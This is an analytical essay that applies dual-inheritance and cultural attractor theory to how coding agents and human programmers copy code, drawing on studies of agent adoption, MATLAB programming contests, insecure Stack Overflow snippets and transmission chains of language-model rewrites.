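# Selection pressures on the code and instructions that coding agents copy

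## Cultural evolution theory and the ways coding agents inherit code

Cultural evolution is the study of how learned things, such as words, recipes, techniques and beliefs, spread and change as people pick them up from one another. Researchers treat a culture as a population of variants, or alternative forms of the same thing, and ask why some become common while others vanish. The two main theories are dual-inheritance theory, which focuses on whom and what people copy, and cultural attractor theory, which focuses on how copied things change as people pass them on.

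Code spreads in a similar way. Programmers read existing programs, take what they need and adapt it. Coding agents, which are programs built on large language models that carry out programming tasks with little supervision, now do much of this work. An agent that adds a feature to a project reads the existing code and any accompanying instructions, then writes code that later agents will read. Some ways of writing a function should therefore become more common, though not necessarily the good ones. An unsafe pattern might spread because agents choose it over alternatives, because their rewrites tend to move code towards it, or only because it is already in many files and agents copy whatever they find. These explanations call for different remedies, and the two theories provide ways to tell them apart.

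### What a coding agent does in a repository

A repository contains a software project's files and the history of changes to them. In *Agentic Much?*, Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026) define a coding agent as a language model that runs in a loop, with access to tools, to complete a given goal. The software around the model, called the harness, supplies tools for searching, reading and editing files, running commands and running the project's tests.

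The loop starts when the harness sends the model a description of the task. The model returns either a tool request or a message that the task is complete. If it returns a tool request, the harness runs the tool (sometimes after the user gives permission), adds the result to the session record and sends the updated record back to the model. The loop ends when the model returns a message that the task is complete. The agent may then commit the change, saving it to the project's history, or open a pull request, a proposal to merge the change into the project.

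Suppose a developer asks an agent to add a page that exports invoices to a spreadsheet. The agent searches the repository for "export", finds an older page that exports customer lists, opens that file and perhaps two others, and writes the new page. It compiles the code, fixes any compiler errors, runs the tests and tries again if they fail. The agent can copy the older page's choice of library, its naming conventions, and its check, or lack of one, that the user has permission to see the data. The older page is a repository precedent, an implementation already in the codebase that an agent may follow. If the repository had held nothing relevant, the agent would have used its default choice, the implementation it picks when it has no example to follow.

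Most projects contain far more text than a model can take in at once, so the agent works from the files it finds by searching. What it inherits therefore depends partly on which files it happens to find. The harness also automatically loads instruction files, such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, at the start of a session. Robbes and colleagues note that agents sometimes write and update these files themselves.

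### How much code agents now write

Estimates of the share of pull requests that agents draft depend on what is counted. GitHub, the largest host of public code, reported that agents drafted more than 40% of the pull requests on its platform in September 2026, or about 110 million, up from 17% in March. EconoTimes (2026), in *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests...*, notes that these totals generally cover both private and public repositories. The visible share is lower for public code alone. Amplifying's *State of the Coding Agent Market* (2026) found an agent's mark on 17.8% of the 1,990 most recent public pull requests at the end of November. In the 32 programming languages that Amplifying tracks, the share for October was 30.1%.

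Both of Amplifying's figures are lower bounds, because many agents leave no mark. In *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, Khosravani and Mockus (2026) searched an archive of more than 180 million repositories for the work of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. A search for the agent's own account found only 28,154 commits. When they also searched commit messages for the agent's signature, the total rose to 850,157. Other agents, including Cursor, left configuration files in tens of thousands of projects but almost no trace in the commits.

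*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) traced 16.4% of merged pull requests and 20.6% of merged lines to AI in 1,152 repositories during the second quarter of 2026, up from 8.8% and 11.1% a quarter earlier. The share of lines is higher because agents tend to submit larger changes. GitHub dates the steepest part of the rise to around June, so a fifth of merged lines is probably too low an estimate for the end of the year.

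New projects adopt coding agents much more often than older ones. Robbes and colleagues estimated that 22% to 29% of 128,018 GitHub projects had adopted agents by February 2026, and 32% to 38% by the end of May. *Agentic Very Much! Adoption of Coding Agent in New GitHub Projects* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) covered only projects less than about seven months old, and found adoption of 72% to 76%. AI had assisted more than a fifth of the commits in about 41% of the new adopters, compared with 21% of the older adopters. But many of the new projects are tools for coding agents, so they are not a cross-section of software, and part of the difference reflects enthusiasts building for other enthusiasts.

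Companies report higher figures for their private code. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, wrote in April 2026 that AI generates 75% of the company's new code and that engineers approve it. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) cites this alongside a much lower figure from Microsoft a year earlier, but warns that the two companies did not measure the same thing.

So agents write between a sixth and two fifths of new public code. In older projects that have adopted agents, the median share of AI-assisted commits is only about 10%. An agent working in an established codebase therefore still copies mostly from people, but one working in a project begun this year may be copying mostly from other agents.

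### Dual-inheritance theory

Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson set out the first theory in *Culture and the Evolutionary Process* (1985). In their account, humans have two interacting systems of inheritance, one genetic and one cultural. Culture is information that people acquire from others by imitation and teaching, and that affects what they do. For example, dairy farming spread because people learned it from one another, and it then gave an advantage to people whose genes let them digest milk as adults.

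Boyd and Richerson adapted the mathematics of population genetics to learning. Children get genes only from their parents, but they also get ideas from teachers, neighbours and friends, and a single broadcaster can pass a trait to thousands. Acerbi and Mesoudi (2015), in *If we are all cultural Darwinians what's the fuss about?*, stress that the modellers tried not to carry over assumptions from genetics that culture does not meet. They kept the method of tracking how common each variant is. They specify who learns from whom and by what rule, then calculate the frequency of each variant after many rounds.

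The rules of most interest are transmission biases, tendencies to copy some variants over others. Under a content bias, learners judge the variants themselves and adopt the one that seems more effective or easier to remember. Under a prestige bias, they copy people whom others hold in high regard, including habits unrelated to the reason for that regard. Under a payoff bias, they copy the variants, or the people, that visibly get better results. The line between content and payoff bias is not sharp. Acerbi and Mesoudi count a learner's own judgement that a technique works better as content bias, and reserve payoff bias for cases where the learner goes by how others have fared.

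Copying is conformist, in the technical sense, only if learners adopt the majority variant more often than its share of the population. If 70% of the population uses variant A, conformist copying means that more than 70% of new learners adopt A. Learners who each copy a randomly chosen person will also usually end up with the majority variant, but they aren't conformist, because only about 70% of them adopt A and its share stays the same apart from chance fluctuations.

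Jansson (2026), in *Modelling cultural evolution*, writes this as an exponent on the popularity of each option. For two variants, where p is the share of A, and without a small constant that Jansson adds so that an option nobody has yet picked keeps some chance, the rule is:

probability of adopting A = pᵅ / (pᵅ + (1 − p)ᵅ)

With α equal to 1, the formula returns p, which is random copying. With α above 1, it exaggerates majorities. At α = 2, 84% of new learners adopt a variant that has a 70% share. Learners don't need to know the majority in the whole population for this to happen. A learner who looks at three randomly chosen examples and copies the variant that appears at least twice will adopt the 70% variant about 78% of the time. An agent that opened three files and followed the most common pattern among them would therefore be conformist in the strict sense, while an agent that opened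 one file and followed it would not, even if both nearly always reproduced the house style.

Jansson illustrates the difference between random and conformist copying with five restaurants that fill up over an evening. When new guests choose in proportion to the existing crowd, the most popular restaurant keeps changing. When they disproportionately favour the crowded restaurant, one takes the lead and keeps it, although nobody in the simulation knows anything about the food. Such conformity preserves whatever is already common and holds back whatever is rare, good or bad. Jansson also recommends random copying as the null hypothesis for markets where people can see one another's choices, because it can produce very unequal popularity without any preference. Likewise, a code pattern's appearance in thousands of repositories does not by itself show that any person or model favours it.

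All these biases are forms of selection because they change how often learners adopt a variant without changing the variant itself. Boyd and Richerson also modelled a different process, guided variation, in which a person acquires a variant, alters it in a non-random direction through trial and error or reasoning, and passes on the altered version, while everyone else copies without bias. If all learners alter the variant in the same direction, the population soon converges on the form they favour without any selection. Acerbi and Mesoudi point out that content bias can only act on existing variation and weakens as that variation runs out, whereas guided variation needs none to start. If every file in a project handles errors badly, choosing among those files cannot produce good error handling, but an agent that improves code as it rewrites can introduce it.

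Philosophers still disagree about how Darwinian the theory is. Tim Lewens proposed that its advocates merely apply population thinking to culture and do not claim that cultural items evolve by natural selection. Houkes (2012), in *Population thinking and natural selection in dual-inheritance theory*, rejects this reading. Houkes grants that recent models of particular cultural patterns do not rely on natural selection of cultural items, but doubts how much they explain, and sees a more ambitious project about adaptation in the theory's account of cumulative culture. Little of this disagreement affects the study of code, which needs selection only in the looser sense of a difference in how often agents copy variants or developers keep them.

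### Cultural attractor theory

The second theory comes from the anthropologist Dan Sperber, who doubts in *Explaining Culture* (1996) that culture spreads by faithful copying. People who retell Cinderella remember some of it, forget some, and rebuild the story as they tell it. If each retelling introduced random errors, the tale would have become unrecognizable long ago. Sperber argues that it has survived because narrators who forget parts of it tend to restore the same striking elements, such as the pumpkin coach and the wicked stepmother.

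*How Darwinian is cultural evolution?* (Claidière, Scott-Phillips and Sperber, 2014) describes every act of cultural transmission as partly preservative and partly constructive. For example, when a lecturer misspells a word, a student taking notes will often write the correct spelling. If transmission were purely preservative, the student would copy the mistake and pass it on. Instead, the student's knowledge of spelling corrects it, and would turn many different misspellings into the same correct word. When constructive processes turn different inputs into similar outputs in this way, the outputs cluster around particular forms, which the theory calls attractors.

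How faithfully people copy depends on what they are trying to do. Claidière and colleagues contrast a child learning to tie shoelaces, who does best to imitate closely, with an experienced cook, who adapts a new recipe to taste the first time they make it. Only the child aims to copy, and only as a means of getting the shoes tied. A coding agent's task is likewise to make a feature work, and closely imitating the neighbouring file is only sometimes the best way to do that.

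A cultural attractor is a statistical pattern rather than a force. Buskell (2017), in *What are cultural attractors?*, quotes Sperber's definition of an attractor as "an abstract, statistical construct, like a mutation rate". An attractor exists when transformations are more likely to lead towards some point than away from it, and so cluster there. The causes of this clustering are called factors of attraction, and they can lie outside the mind. Human colour vision keeps the meaning of "red" stable across speakers, while the meaning of "indigo" may be stable because of the cloth that people dye with it. For a coding agent, such factors could include what the model absorbed in training, a compiler that rejects certain forms, or a formatting tool that rewrites every file to one style. A finding that agents' rewrites converge on some pattern therefore describes an attractor without explaining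 its cause.

### The dispute over faithful copying

Sperber turned this into an objection to the first theory. Natural selection works on genes because mutation is rare, so a favoured gene stays the same long enough for its advantage to accumulate. But people change almost everything they pass on. If that is right, selection among cultural variants has nothing stable to act on, and traditions must persist because of attraction.

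Joseph Henrich and Boyd replied in 2002, in *On Modeling Cognition and Culture*, by accepting the premises and denying that the conclusion follows. In their first model, ideas vary continuously and learners reconstruct them under the pull of strong attractors, while a weak bias affects whom they learn from. The attractors sort the ideas into a few distinct types, which gives selection discrete things to act on. Once learners seldom cross from one type to another, the weak bias decides which type wins. The second model showed that a population can transmit a trait accurately even when individuals make frequent errors, because the way learners draw on others can cancel out individual mistakes. The third gave conditions under which improvements accumulate despite incomplete transmission and errors of inference.

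The two sides have since moved closer but still disagree. Claidière and colleagues accept that learners who draw on several models can offset individual errors. They also propose treating perfect copying as one possible pattern of transformation among many, which makes selection a special case of attraction. Acerbi and Mesoudi object that if attraction covers every directional change, from a narrator restoring Cinderella's pumpkin coach to parents choosing a popular baby name, the term no longer distinguishes one process from another. They reserve attraction for cases in which the item changes in transmission, and place it at the opposite end of a continuum from selection among faithfully copied variants. Where a given case falls on the continuum has to be measured, and the answer can depend on the level of detail examined.

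The narrow sense is more useful for code. If agents select an unsafe variant, removing it from the files they read may help, but if they transform safe code into unsafe code, cleaning the files will achieve little because the next rewrite brings the problem back. Whether an agent has copied code faithfully also depends on the level of detail. An agent that reads a function and writes a similar one may keep the same library, alter the structure a little and change most of the variable names.

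Morin (2016), in *Reasons to be fussy about cultural evolution*, defends the attraction theorists' side of the remaining disagreement. Morin argues that cultural transmission relies chiefly on argument, deliberate communication and selective trust, whose function may not be faithful reproduction. Morin also doubts that the division between content biases and context biases (those, like prestige and conformity, that depend on the source or the number of users) always describes well how people learn. This second doubt has some force for language models, because a model receives the code, the author's name in a comment and the warning in the documentation as text in one stream, whereas a human apprentice sees the master and the technique separately. An experimenter has to vary these parts of the text one at a time to learn which of them had the effect.

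### A worked example with two variants

A small model shows how selection and transformation combine. Suppose each file in a population contains one of two variants of a function, A or B. In each round, agents write a new set of files, copying each from an old one. Their copying errors favor B. An agent copying A writes B 30% of the time, and an agent copying B writes A 5% of the time.

Suppose first that agents have no preference about which files to copy. If p is the share of A, the next share is 0.70p + 0.05(1 − p). The share stops changing when the flow out of A equals the flow into it, that is, when 0.30p = 0.05(1 − p). This gives p = 0.05/0.35, or 14%, whatever the starting share. A population that is all A falls to 70% A after one round and 15% after ten. B becomes the dominant form even though agents have no preference for copying it.

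If agents instead copy any given A file twice as often as any given B file, the share of A among the copied files becomes s = 2p/(1 + p), and the next share of A is 0.70s + 0.05(1 − s). The share of A settles at 46%, so A is still in the minority despite the agents' preference for it.

| Share of A, starting from half | After 1 round | 2 rounds | 5 rounds | 10 rounds | Settles at |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
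| Two-to-one preference for A, exact copying | 67% | 80% | 97% | 99.9% | 100% |
| No preference, biased changes | 38% | 29% | 18% | 15% | 14% |
| Two-to-one preference for A, biased changes | 48% | 47% | 46% | 46% | 46% |

Agents would have to prefer A by 2.25 to one for it to hold even half of the population. No preference could lift A above 70%, because three in ten copies change into B regardless of what the agents choose to copy.

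The same model illustrates the case Henrich and Boyd had in mind. If both kinds of change are a hundred times rarer, at 0.3% from A to B and 0.05% from B to A, the errors are as lopsided as before. Without a preference, A would still settle at 14%, though much more slowly, but with the two-to-one preference it now settles above 99%. Selection dominates when changes are rare, but frequent changes can overwhelm it. Sperber and the dual-inheritance theorists could therefore both be right about the cases they were considering.

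Researchers who study repositories can't tell from the number of files that use B whether agents prefer B or prefer A but keep changing it into B when they copy it. To separate these explanations, an experimenter has to measure how often agents copy each variant when shown both, and what they write when shown only one.

### Model weights and context as two channels

Neither theory was developed with software agents in mind, but both can plausibly be applied to them. *Machine Culture* (2023), by Levin Brinkmann and colleagues, argues that intelligent machines now alter the variation, transmission and selection of culture. Researchers who pass texts along chains of language models have borrowed the idea of an attractor directly. Those who count coding agents have mostly described the same process in engineering terms. Khosravani and Mockus, for example, treat it as a software supply chain problem.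 They warn that generated code may spread biased patterns from a model's training data and degrade the material that future models train on.

Agents inherit code through two channels, the model's weights and its context. The weights are the numbers that training adjusts so that the model predicts its training text well. Patterns common in that text, which includes a great deal of public code, shape the agent's default choices. The context is everything the agent reads while it works, including source files, error messages, instruction files, and agent skills, which are folders of instructions that people and agents copy from one repository to another. The weights stay fixed until a developer trains a new version, but the context can change within seconds, and what one agent writes into a repository may be in another agent's context within hours. Published code can also enter a later training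 set and eventually influence the weights of a new model.

An agent's weights and its context both carry culture. The weights resemble genes in that they shape how the agent handles whatever it reads, much as inherited perception and memory do for people. But unlike genes, which do not store recipes or spelling, the weights also hold a great deal of cultural material, including particular code patterns that people invented and published. The two channels differ mainly in speed and in how directly anyone can inspect or edit them.

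The transmission biases also apply to coding agents, with some adjustment. An agent shows content bias if, given two implementations, it tends to pick the one with a certain feature, such as being shorter, regardless of where each appears or how common it is. Conformity requires, as before, that the agent adopt a variant more often than the variant's share of what it has read would predict. The nearest thing to prestige bias would be a preference for code from official documentation or a famous project. Payoff bias is harder to identify because the code it produces may look the same as code produced by trial and error. An agent that copies a solution because a note beside it records a good test score shows payoff bias. An agent that rewrites its own code until the tests pass is learning by trial and error, which is a form of guided variation.

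Shared weights may make attraction stronger among agents than it is among people. Claidière and colleagues trace attractors to constructive biases that many members of a population share. Two sessions of the same model share these biases exactly, apart from randomness in the output and differences in context, whereas people share them only roughly. Amplifying attributes 83% of all visible agent output on GitHub to Claude Code. The figure overstates its share, since Claude Code signs its work by default and several rivals do not, but a few families of models evidently produce most of the output. A modest tendency in one of them to turn A into B would affect millions of files, whereas the quirks of individual programmers might have cancelled out.

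The fidelity of copying varies far more among coding agents than in human culture. A person has to reconstruct a story to pass it on, whereas an agent can copy one file exactly with a single command and rewrite a similar file from top to bottom in the same session. Copied folders of instructions should therefore lie near the preservative end of Acerbi and Mesoudi's continuum, and freshly written functions nearer the reconstructive end.

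The analogy is weakest over who does the selecting. In the simplest models of cultural transmission, the learner who picks a variant also passes it on. An agent's output has to get past other parties before any later agent sees it. Developers write the task and may name the library to use. Automated tests reject some changes, reviewers reject others, and someone may delete the code a month later. How much of this filtering people do varies a great deal. Among 268 merged agent pull requests from the summer of 2026, all in repositories that belonged to an organisation or had at least ten stars from users, Amplifying found a human reviewer other than the author in 44%. The filtering also seems to affect agents' work and people's work similarly. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* traced to AI 16.8% of submitted pull requests and 16.4% of merged ones in the second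 quarter of 2026.

Those totals don't distinguish between variants. Reviewers could accept almost everything and still reliably remove one kind of mistake, or they could accept the one harmful pattern because it looks like the rest of the file. A variant may become more common in a repository because of how the agent read the code, how it rewrote it, or what the developers chose to keep, and the commit history shows only the combined result.

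## How human programmers copy code from one another

MathWorks, the company that makes the MATLAB programming language, ran online programming contests between 1998 and 2012 in which anyone could copy an entry, change it and submit the result. It published each entry's code, score and author's username. This left a much fuller record of copying than a repository's history, which seldom shows what its programmers read before they wrote. *Innovation and cumulative culture through tweaks and leaps in online programming contests* (Miu, Gulley and colleagues, 2018) analysed 19 contests with 47,967 entries. The average contest drew about 120 participants and 2,400 entries.

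Each contest lasted a week and set one problem for which a program could find good solutions, but not a perfect one, in the time available. Scores depended mainly on the quality of the solution and the speed of the program, with a smaller penalty for complicated code. The prizes were things like T-shirts, so people competed mostly for reputation.

Miu and colleagues measured copying by counting the lines that two entries shared, doubling that number and dividing it by the total number of lines in both. If an entry of 100 lines and an entry of 120 lines share 90 lines, their similarity is 180/220, or 0.82. Two lines count as the same only if their characters match, ignoring spaces and capitalization, so the measure misses some copying. A participant who renamed a variable throughout a copied program would seem to have written many new lines. Entries written independently seldom look similar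 by this measure. Entries in the same contest shared 200 lines on average, while entries from different contests shared eight. In 13 of the contests, participants could see only their own entries for the first two days, and most entries from that period had little in common.

### Small changes and large departures

Once participants could read one another's code, they copied heavily. At least half the lines were new in only 3.8% of entries, and half of all entries had a similarity above 0.9 to the leading entry at the time. Participants favored the leading entry over newer ones, as only 26% of entries were that similar to entries submitted after the leader.

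Most participants made a small change to the leading entry, which Miu and colleagues call a tweak. Others submitted something very different, called a leap. Tweaks outnumbered leaps by two or three to one among all entries, but by 16 to one among entries that took the lead, so a tweak was five to eight times as likely to take the lead. Leaps that took the lead improved the score about eleven times as much on average as tweaks that did, which implies that leaps produced roughly 40% of the total improvement. Per attempt, a leap added somewhat more to the best score than a tweak did, but most leaps failed badly, and a leap probably also took longer to write.

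Copying made the entries more alike. Miu and colleagues divided each contest into successive batches of entries and counted the distinct lines of code in each batch. This number fell by about 13% with each tenth of the contest. Scores improved over the same period, and the best solution ended up about 40 times better than the first. They warn that a group that keeps refining the leading entry may neglect a better approach whose first version scores poorly.

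Nine in ten entries drew directly on five or fewer earlier entries, but when the researchers traced each line back to the entry that first introduced it, they found an average of 49 original sources. Successful entries contained lines from an average of 19 contestants. Participants who copied one good program also got everything its authors had copied, probably including lines that none of them had examined closely.

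The contestants who did best mixed copying with invention. Miu, Gulley and colleagues (2020), in *Flexible learning, rather than inveterate innovation or copying, drives cumulative knowledge gain*, examined 1,964 participants in the same contests, of whom 22% took the lead at least once. Participants rarely took the lead if their entries were always similar to the leading entry, and hardly ever if their entries were never similar to it. The contestants most likely to succeed submitted entries that were fairly similar to the leading one on average but varied widely in how much they copied.

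Part of this advantage may come from persistence. Contestants who took the lead submitted, on average, ten times as many entries as those who never did. Someone who submits more entries has more chances to lead and also tends to show a wider range of copying. The 30% of contestants who submitted a single entry could show no range. The statistical model adjusts for average score but not for the number of entries, so it can't separate the effect of flexibility from the effect of submitting more entries.

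### Payoff, prestige and conformity in the contests

The evidence for payoff bias is strong. Participants could see every score, and they copied the best-scoring entry. They then used the score to guide their changes to the copy, so the contests combined selection among entries with guided variation.

After a few days most entries are near-copies of the leader, so the best-scoring code is also the most common, and participants end up with the same program whether they copy by score (payoff bias) or by popularity (conformity). Miu and colleagues argue that payoff bias alone can produce this uniformity. The two can be distinguished after a successful leap, when the new leader differs from everything before it. Conformists would ignore the new leader because no one else uses its code yet, while participants copying by score would switch to it at once. The similarity charts show contest populations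 abandoning one family of solutions for another after such leaps, which fits payoff bias much better.

Prestige is harder to isolate. In their 2020 study, Miu and colleagues gave each entry an influence score, scaled from 0 to 1, based on its average similarity to later entries by other people. They then compared entries while holding contest scores constant. Entries that never led, but were submitted by people who led with another entry in the same contest, had 0.135 more influence than entries by people who never led. Entries that took the lead had 0.175 more influence than entries by people who never led. The effect also appeared across contests. Among 96 people who had entered at least three contests, those who had led only in a different contest had 0.12 more influence than those who had never led in any. Participants also reported remembering good players from earlier contests and watching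 for their submissions.

The apparent effect of prestige has other possible explanations. The analysis counts anyone who ever took the lead as a leader, even for entries they submitted before then, when they may have had no reputation. Successful contestants also tended to stay close to the leading entry. Since nearly everyone else was copying that entry too, later programs would resemble theirs even if nobody had looked at their work. Miu and colleagues acknowledge that two entries can be similar because both copied a third. People may also copy a skilled programmer's losing entry because they recognise a good idea in it, which would be content bias. To separate prestige from these alternatives, the organisers would have had to hide the usernames or attach them to entries at random. The contests therefore establish that people copied by payoff, and make it plausible that they also copied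 by prestige.

### Insecure Stack Overflow code in apps and repositories

The contest score covered everything the organisers cared about, but programmers who copy from the web usually have less information for judging code. On Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, readers vote on posts, the person who asked can mark one answer as accepted, and users earn reputation points from votes. A reader can quickly find out whether a piece of code runs, but it is much harder to tell whether the code is secure.

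Fischer, Böttinger and colleagues (2017), in *Stack Overflow Considered Harmful?*, searched 1,305,820 free Android apps for security code copied from Stack Overflow. They collected 4,019 security-related snippets from the site, labelled some by hand and trained a classifier on these to label the rest. The classifier rated about 30% of the distinct snippets insecure. They then searched the compiled apps for code with nearly the same structure and the same constants. They found security-related snippets in 15.4% of the apps, and 97.9% of those apps contained at least one insecure snippet.

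One snippet appeared in 180,388 of the 196,403 apps with insecure code. It switches off the check that an app is talking to the intended server, which lets an attacker on the network impersonate that server. All the other insecure snippets together appeared in 43,941 apps, or 3.4% of the sample.

Even the 180,388 matches may not all be copies. The snippet disables the check by leaving the required methods empty, so it has almost no structure to compare, and Fischer and colleagues identified it by the names of those methods. Java fixes these names, so a developer who emptied the same methods without ever visiting Stack Overflow would also have produced a match. Some of the matches may therefore come from developers who arrived at the same shortcut independently, which would be closer to attraction than to copying.

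In *An Empirical Study of C++ Vulnerabilities in Crowd-Sourced Code Examples*, Verdi, Sami and colleagues (2019) reviewed C++ snippets from 1,325 answers that programmers had linked to in files on GitHub. They found 99 vulnerable snippets in 69 of the answers. GitHub files linked to those 69 answers 2,859 times, though a link doesn't prove that the programmer copied the vulnerable part. In a sample of 287 files that seemed to contain a copied flaw, 253 still had it and developers had fixed the other 34. The researchers reported 174 problems to the projects and got 15 replies. Nobody disputed the flaws, but eight developers chose to leave the code alone because they did not expect attackers to be able to reach it, and two said they had fixed it.

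The original snippets are seldom fixed either. In *Stack Overflow Meets Replication*, Jallow and Bugiel (2025) traced 2,370 of the snippets from the Android study, including 687 insecure ones. Users had fixed nine of the insecure ones between 2016 and 2023. When someone does fix a snippet, existing copies stay unchanged unless a developer notices. *Measuring the Effects of Stack Overflow Code Snippet Evolution* (2024) searched 11,479 popular GitHub projects for outdated versions of 1.5 million snippets. CISPA, the research centre behind the study, reports in *Outdated code snippets from Stack Overflow jeopardise software security* (2024) that security fixes often never reached the software that had reused the code.

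### Whether developers copied insecure code more than secure code

Detecting a preference for insecure code requires comparing the code developers copied with the code available on Stack Overflow. The Android study's figures allow a rough comparison. The second column of the table gives the insecure share of the answer snippets that Fischer and colleagues labelled by hand, and the last column gives the insecure share of the matches in apps. The two shares would be about equal if developers had copied without regard to security or anything related to it.

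| Kind of code | Insecure share of labelled answers | Apps with insecure snippet | Apps with secure snippet | Insecure share in apps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secure connections (TLS) | 64% | 183,268 | 441 | 99.8% |
| Symmetric encryption | 84% | 21,239 | 19,452 | 52% |
| Public-key encryption | 22% | 114 | 698 | 14% |
| Random numbers | 97% | 8,228 | 4,100 | 67% |
| Hashing | 4% | 14 | 4,012 | 0.3% |

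Insecure code was less common in the apps than on the site in four of the five categories, and more common in the fifth, connection code. The snippet with the empty methods accounts for most of the apps in that category, but even without it, at least 2,880 apps contained insecure connection code and only 441 contained secure code, an insecure share of about 87%. The comparison is crude because most of the matches were to snippets in questions, whereas the hand-labelled sample came from answers, and because an app with both kinds of code counts in both columns. A single popular snippet can also determine the result for a category. One example of weak encryption accounts for 18,000 of the 21,239 apps in the second row. Still, the table shows no sign of a general preference for insecure code.

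*How Reliable is the Crowdsourced Knowledge of Security Implementation?* (Fischer, Wang and colleagues, 2019) compared copying of secure and insecure code within Stack Overflow itself. The researchers grouped near-identical pieces of Java security code and labelled 785 answers secure and 644 insecure. Groups of insecure code had 3.8 members on average, and groups of secure code had 3.0. The difference is statistically significant, but the researchers class its size as negligible. A randomly chosen insecure group is larger than a randomly chosen secure group only slightly more often than it is smaller. The sample includes only code that had been posted at least twice, so it can't show whether insecure code is more likely to be copied in the first place.

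The C++ links are stronger evidence that programmers copy vulnerable code more often. GitHub files contained 14,779 links to the 1,770 answers that Verdi and colleagues started from, or about eight per answer. The 69 vulnerable answers averaged 41 each. More than half of those 69 answers' links went to code with one type of flaw, a loop that may never end, but the other vulnerable answers still averaged about 20. However, nobody compared the vulnerable answers with secure ones of similar age, length or popularity. The reviewers had also set aside very short snippets as harmless, so the vulnerable group had longer pieces of code, which programmers may have had more reason to reuse and credit.

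The site's signals did little to help developers avoid insecure code. In the 2019 study, askers accepted 38% of the secure answers and 37% of the insecure ones. Users who wrote secure answers had somewhat higher reputations, but about a third of the answers from the site's most trusted users were insecure, compared with 45% overall. In the Android study, the most-copied insecure snippets had more views and higher scores than the least-copied ones. They were also more likely to have a comment warning that they were unsafe, perhaps because code that more people read is more likely to be both copied and criticized.

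Developers seem to have copied insecure code about as readily as secure code, except in connection code, where insecure snippets spread much further than secure ones. This can happen even if no one prefers insecure code, because a developer whose app can't connect can remove the error by pasting in a few lines that skip the check. The secure solution requires certificates and more complicated code. The largest group of insecure answers in the 2019 study contained 32 near-copies of this shortcut. Askers had accepted 13 of them, and only one answer in the group warned against using the shortcut in a finished product.

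## Texts passed along chains of language models

The Android study showed which snippets had reached finished apps, but not what each developer changed while copying them. Psychologists study such changes with transmission chains. The first participant receives a text and writes a version of it, the second sees only that version and writes another, and so on, as in the game of telephone. When researchers run a chain on a language model, each participant is a new session with no memory of earlier ones, so only the text is passed on.

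### Human-like biases in ChatGPT's summaries

Acerbi and Stubbersfield (2023), in *Large language models show human-like content biases in transmission chain experiments*, gave the January 2023 version of ChatGPT the material from five earlier studies of people. They asked it to summarize each story, make it shorter and omit information if necessary, then fed the summary back with the same request. Each experiment had five chains of three summaries. The last column of the table gives the estimated difference in the share of details that survived.

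| Details that survived better | Example | Compared with | Advantage (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent with gender stereotypes | A wife cooks for a dinner party | She goes out for drinks first | 5.8 |
| Negative | A passenger sits near a man with a cold | She gets a seat in business class | 11.7 |
| Social | A student has an affair with a professor | The student oversleeps | 32.1 |
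| Threatening | A shoe strap can cause sprained ankles | The shoe's fabric may smell | 52.3 |
| Negative, social or biologically strange | Hairs on a man's chin turn into spiders | Other details of a creation myth | 7.6 |

People had shown similar preferences, with small differences. For example, ChatGPT kept gossip better than other social information, while people kept both equally well. Acerbi and Stubbersfield attribute the human biases to evolved habits of attention and memory, and ChatGPT's biases to its training text, which people with those habits wrote and passed on.

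Because the prompt asked for a shorter story, ChatGPT mostly dropped details and invented little. In dual-inheritance theory, this is content bias, and the competing variants are the details of a single story. The result depends on counting only the details that survive. *Humans create more novelty than ChatGPT when asked to retell a story* had 1,068 people rate whole retellings, including anything new in them, and found that the emotions stayed stable. Both findings could hold if a reteller keeps the negative details and adds material that offsets them.

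Most of the change came in the first summary, and the next two largely repeated the first. Three rounds of shortening can't show where a text ends up if models keep rewriting it.

### Fifty rewrites of twenty texts

Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024), in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, ran much longer chains to look for cultural attractors, the forms that texts tend towards as they are repeatedly changed. They started from 20 human-written texts: ten news articles, five scientific abstracts and five social media comments, chosen to cover a wide range on each property they planned to measure. Each chain had 50 generations and used one of three tasks. In "rephrase", the model had to reword the text without changing its meaning. In "take inspiration", it wrote a new text inspired by the one it received. In "continue", it wrote what came next and passed on only the continuation.

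The experiment included five chains for every combination of text and task on each of six models, for a total of 1,800 chains. The models were GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini, two sizes of Llama 3, Mistral-7B and Mixtral-8x7B. Software then scored each text on four properties. Toxicity is the estimated probability that the text is rude or disrespectful. Positivity runs from −1 to 1 and depends on the emotions the words convey. Difficulty approximates the years of schooling a reader needs, based on sentence length and the share of long words. Length is the number of characters.

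One starting text was an angry comment from a Vietnam veteran who told another user that he was no friend. After 50 rounds of rephrasing by GPT-3.5, the writer was still ending the friendship, but in calmer words. The "take inspiration" chain ended in an essay on empathy and authentic relationships, and the "continue" chain ended in a eulogy for a dear friend.

### The position and strength of an attractor

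Perez and colleagues measured attraction by comparing the end of each chain with its beginning. Let x₀ be the value of some property in the starting text and x₅₀ its value after 50 generations. For each model, task and property, they fitted a straight line through the 100 chains:

x₅₀ = I + s·x₀

Here I is the intercept and s is the slope. If s is 1 and I is 0, texts on average end where they started. If s is 0, every text is expected to end at I, whatever its starting value.

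The next step treats 50 generations as one long move and asks what happens if the move repeats. A text at the attractor should stay there, so its position l must satisfy l = I + s·l, which gives:

l = I / (1 − s)

Subtracting this equation from the first gives x₅₀ − l = s·(x₀ − l). Each block of 50 generations multiplies the distance from the attractor by s, so after k blocks the distance is sᵏ times the original. The distance approaches zero if s is between −1 and 1. Perez and colleagues define the strength of the attractor as 1 − s, the share of the distance that one block removes.

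Suppose the line for difficulty has an intercept of 6 and a slope of 0.5. The attractor is at 6/(1 − 0.5) = 12 years of schooling, and its strength is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. A text that starts at 20 should fall to 16 after 50 generations and 14 after 100, while one that starts at 8 should rise to 10 and then 11. With an intercept of 10.8 and a slope of 0.1, the attractor would still be at 12, but its strength would be 0.9, and a text that starts at 20 would fall to 12.8 after 50 generations.

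An attractor can be strong even if each step changes the text only slightly. If the pull were equal at every generation, a slope of 0.5 over 50 generations would require each rewrite to remove only 1.4% of the remaining distance to the attractor, which is too little to notice in a single output.

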